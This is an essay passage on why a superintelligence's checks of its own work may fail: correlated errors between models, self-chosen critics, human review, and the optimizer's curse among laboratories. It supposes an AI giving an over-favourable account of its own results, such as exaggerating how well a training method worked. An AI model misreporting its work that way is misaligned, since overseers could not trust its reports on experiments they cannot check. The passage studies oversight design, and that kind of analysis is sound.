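A superintelligence could check its own work many times, but a copy with the same training and the same theory would tend to repeat the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found some of this in today's models, which tend to do badly on the same questions. The correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.62 for events after their training data ended. If the errors themselves were correlated to that degree, averaging any number of such models would reduce error no more than averaging about 1.6 independent forecasters.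 Likewise, the close agreement among Kauk's 241 models shouldn't be counted as 241 separate judgments.

An AI's account of its own work may also be too favourable. If it exaggerated how well a new training method worked, people could find out by comparing it with their own methods, but they could make no such comparison for an untried experiment.

A superintelligence could build critics with different training data and methods, and reward them for finding faults in its reasoning. That should catch many errors. But the superintelligence would choose how the critics differ from it, and it may not think to vary an assumption it has never doubted. Human reviewers would be more independent, although they might not be able to follow its reasoning.

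Having many decision-makers brings back the optimizer's curse in another form. If any one of ten laboratories can go ahead with a dangerous experiment, the one with the lowest risk estimate is the most likely to do so. With the same errors as before, that estimate would typically be about 35 times too low. A single decision-maker avoids this problem. So does letting any of several independent reviewers stop an experiment, though this would also block some safe ones.
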